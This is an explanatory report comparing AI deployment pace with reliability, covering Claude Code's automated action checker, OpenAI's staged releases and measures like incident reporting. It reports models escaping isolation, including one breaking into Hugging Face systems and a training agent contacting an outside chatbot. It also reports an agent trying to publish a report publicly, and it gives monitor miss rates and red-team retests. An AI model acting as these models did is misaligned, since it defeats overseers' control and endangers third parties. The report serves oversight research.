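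Organisations have good reason to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work, given doubts about its reliability, but they will do so only if somebody checks reliability before the system goes into use. In aviation, the law requires the FAA to do this. Where nobody has that job, organisations may adopt AI as fast as people's trust allows.

### Who sets the pace

For many users of coding agents, the developer sets the pace of deployment through its default settings. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that, beginning a week later, new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and small teams would start in "auto mode". In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer approves each action. Users who had chosen another default kept it, and anyone could switch back. Large business customers had longer to review the change.

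Anthropic judged auto mode by whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This resembles Kalra and Groves' 10% rule, since the machine only has to beat the person it replaces. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers had shown that this was a low standard.

A more reliable check on each action does not guarantee less harm overall, because people may respond by giving the agent more to do. In the experiment, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%. If those rates held in real use, users would have to run nearly eight times as many actions to cancel out the gain. Anthropic found that business users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, far short of an eightfold increase, although code changes are only a rough measure of how much an agent does.

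OpenAI deploys its models in stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model begins in isolated research systems, then goes to staff for everyday work, and finally to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a review. The move to staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

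OpenAI tightened these requirements after an incident in July 2026, when one of its models escaped isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

A second escape in September shows how much the speed of a response depends on people. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It has also set its monitoring to stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet. This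 should matter more, because most of the delay in September came after a person had started looking.

As 日本時事新聞 describes them, these stages depend on OpenAI's judgment rather than on a fixed failure rate like those in ETOPS. OpenAI's other gates often depend on capability. *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Such a gate accounts for how much damage a model could do, which is important, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves.

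In aviation, the manufacturer supplies the data, the airline asks for longer routes and the FAA decides. An AI company often does all three jobs itself. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk, but it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could check a company's evidence but would have no power to delay a release.

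### Comparing practical measures

Five measures could bring the pace closer to what a system's reliability justifies. They differ in which error they correct, and some of them can make the other error worse:

| Measure | Effect on overtrust | Effect on undertrust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish failure rates along with the amount of use | Reveals systems that fail often | Reveals systems that fail rarely |
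| Plant test errors for reviewers to find | Shows reviewers what they miss | Can increase it if reviewers take planted errors for real ones |
| Limit irreversible actions | Makes it less harmful | Makes a system safer to try |
| Report incidents | Reveals hidden failures | Can increase it if reports omit the amount of use |
| Test again after updates | Catches new faults | Shows when old faults have gone |

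Walliser and colleagues' drone experiment suggests that published failure rates help people who have to decide about a particular system. Whether such figures reach the public is less clear. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) describes Waymo's safety data as among the most extensive publicly available, yet only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car. Many of them have probably never seen the data, and others may doubt the company's own figures.

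Airports already test screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows them whether they caught the fake. The practice makes sense because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory bag search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Anthropic's experiment showed that planting errors in permission prompts is feasible, but it measured detection without trying to improve it. If an agent makes one dangerous request in 1,000 and an employer plants ten more, dangerous requests are still about 1% of the total, so reviewers may not become much more alert. The employer would still learn how often reviewers catch errors. For example, a reviewer who catches six of 40 planted errors probably has a detection rate between 7% and 29%, which is too low to protect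 a customer database.

Limiting irreversible actions works even if nobody's trust becomes more accurate. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If people had to check only those, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need eight checks. At 15 seconds each, they would take two minutes, while checking every action would take more than four hours. The difficulty is recognising which actions are dangerous. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a simple list of destructive commands would probably have missed it.

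Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given how little its testers caught, such reviews will probably work only if they are rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

The best evidence for incident reporting comes from ETOPS, where engine-shutdown rates halved while manufacturers investigated shutdowns and corrected their causes. OpenAI's policy has some of the same features. The company investigates failed safeguards even when no harm results, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. But if staff disagree about publishing, the company's own safety group decides.

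Updates can introduce faults even when they make a system better overall. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with simulated misbehaviour, and Anthropic then strengthened the check. In Apollo's retest, on attacks Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the old version had missed 120 attacks out of 1,000, the new one would catch 60 of them but miss about 18 that the old one had stopped, and only a repeated test could find those 18.

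Test results also go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of the safeguard under test. But agents are much faster to test than engines. If a task takes a minute and a computer can grade the result, 100 copies of an agent can finish the 3,000 runs needed to support a claim of 99.9% reliability in half an hour.
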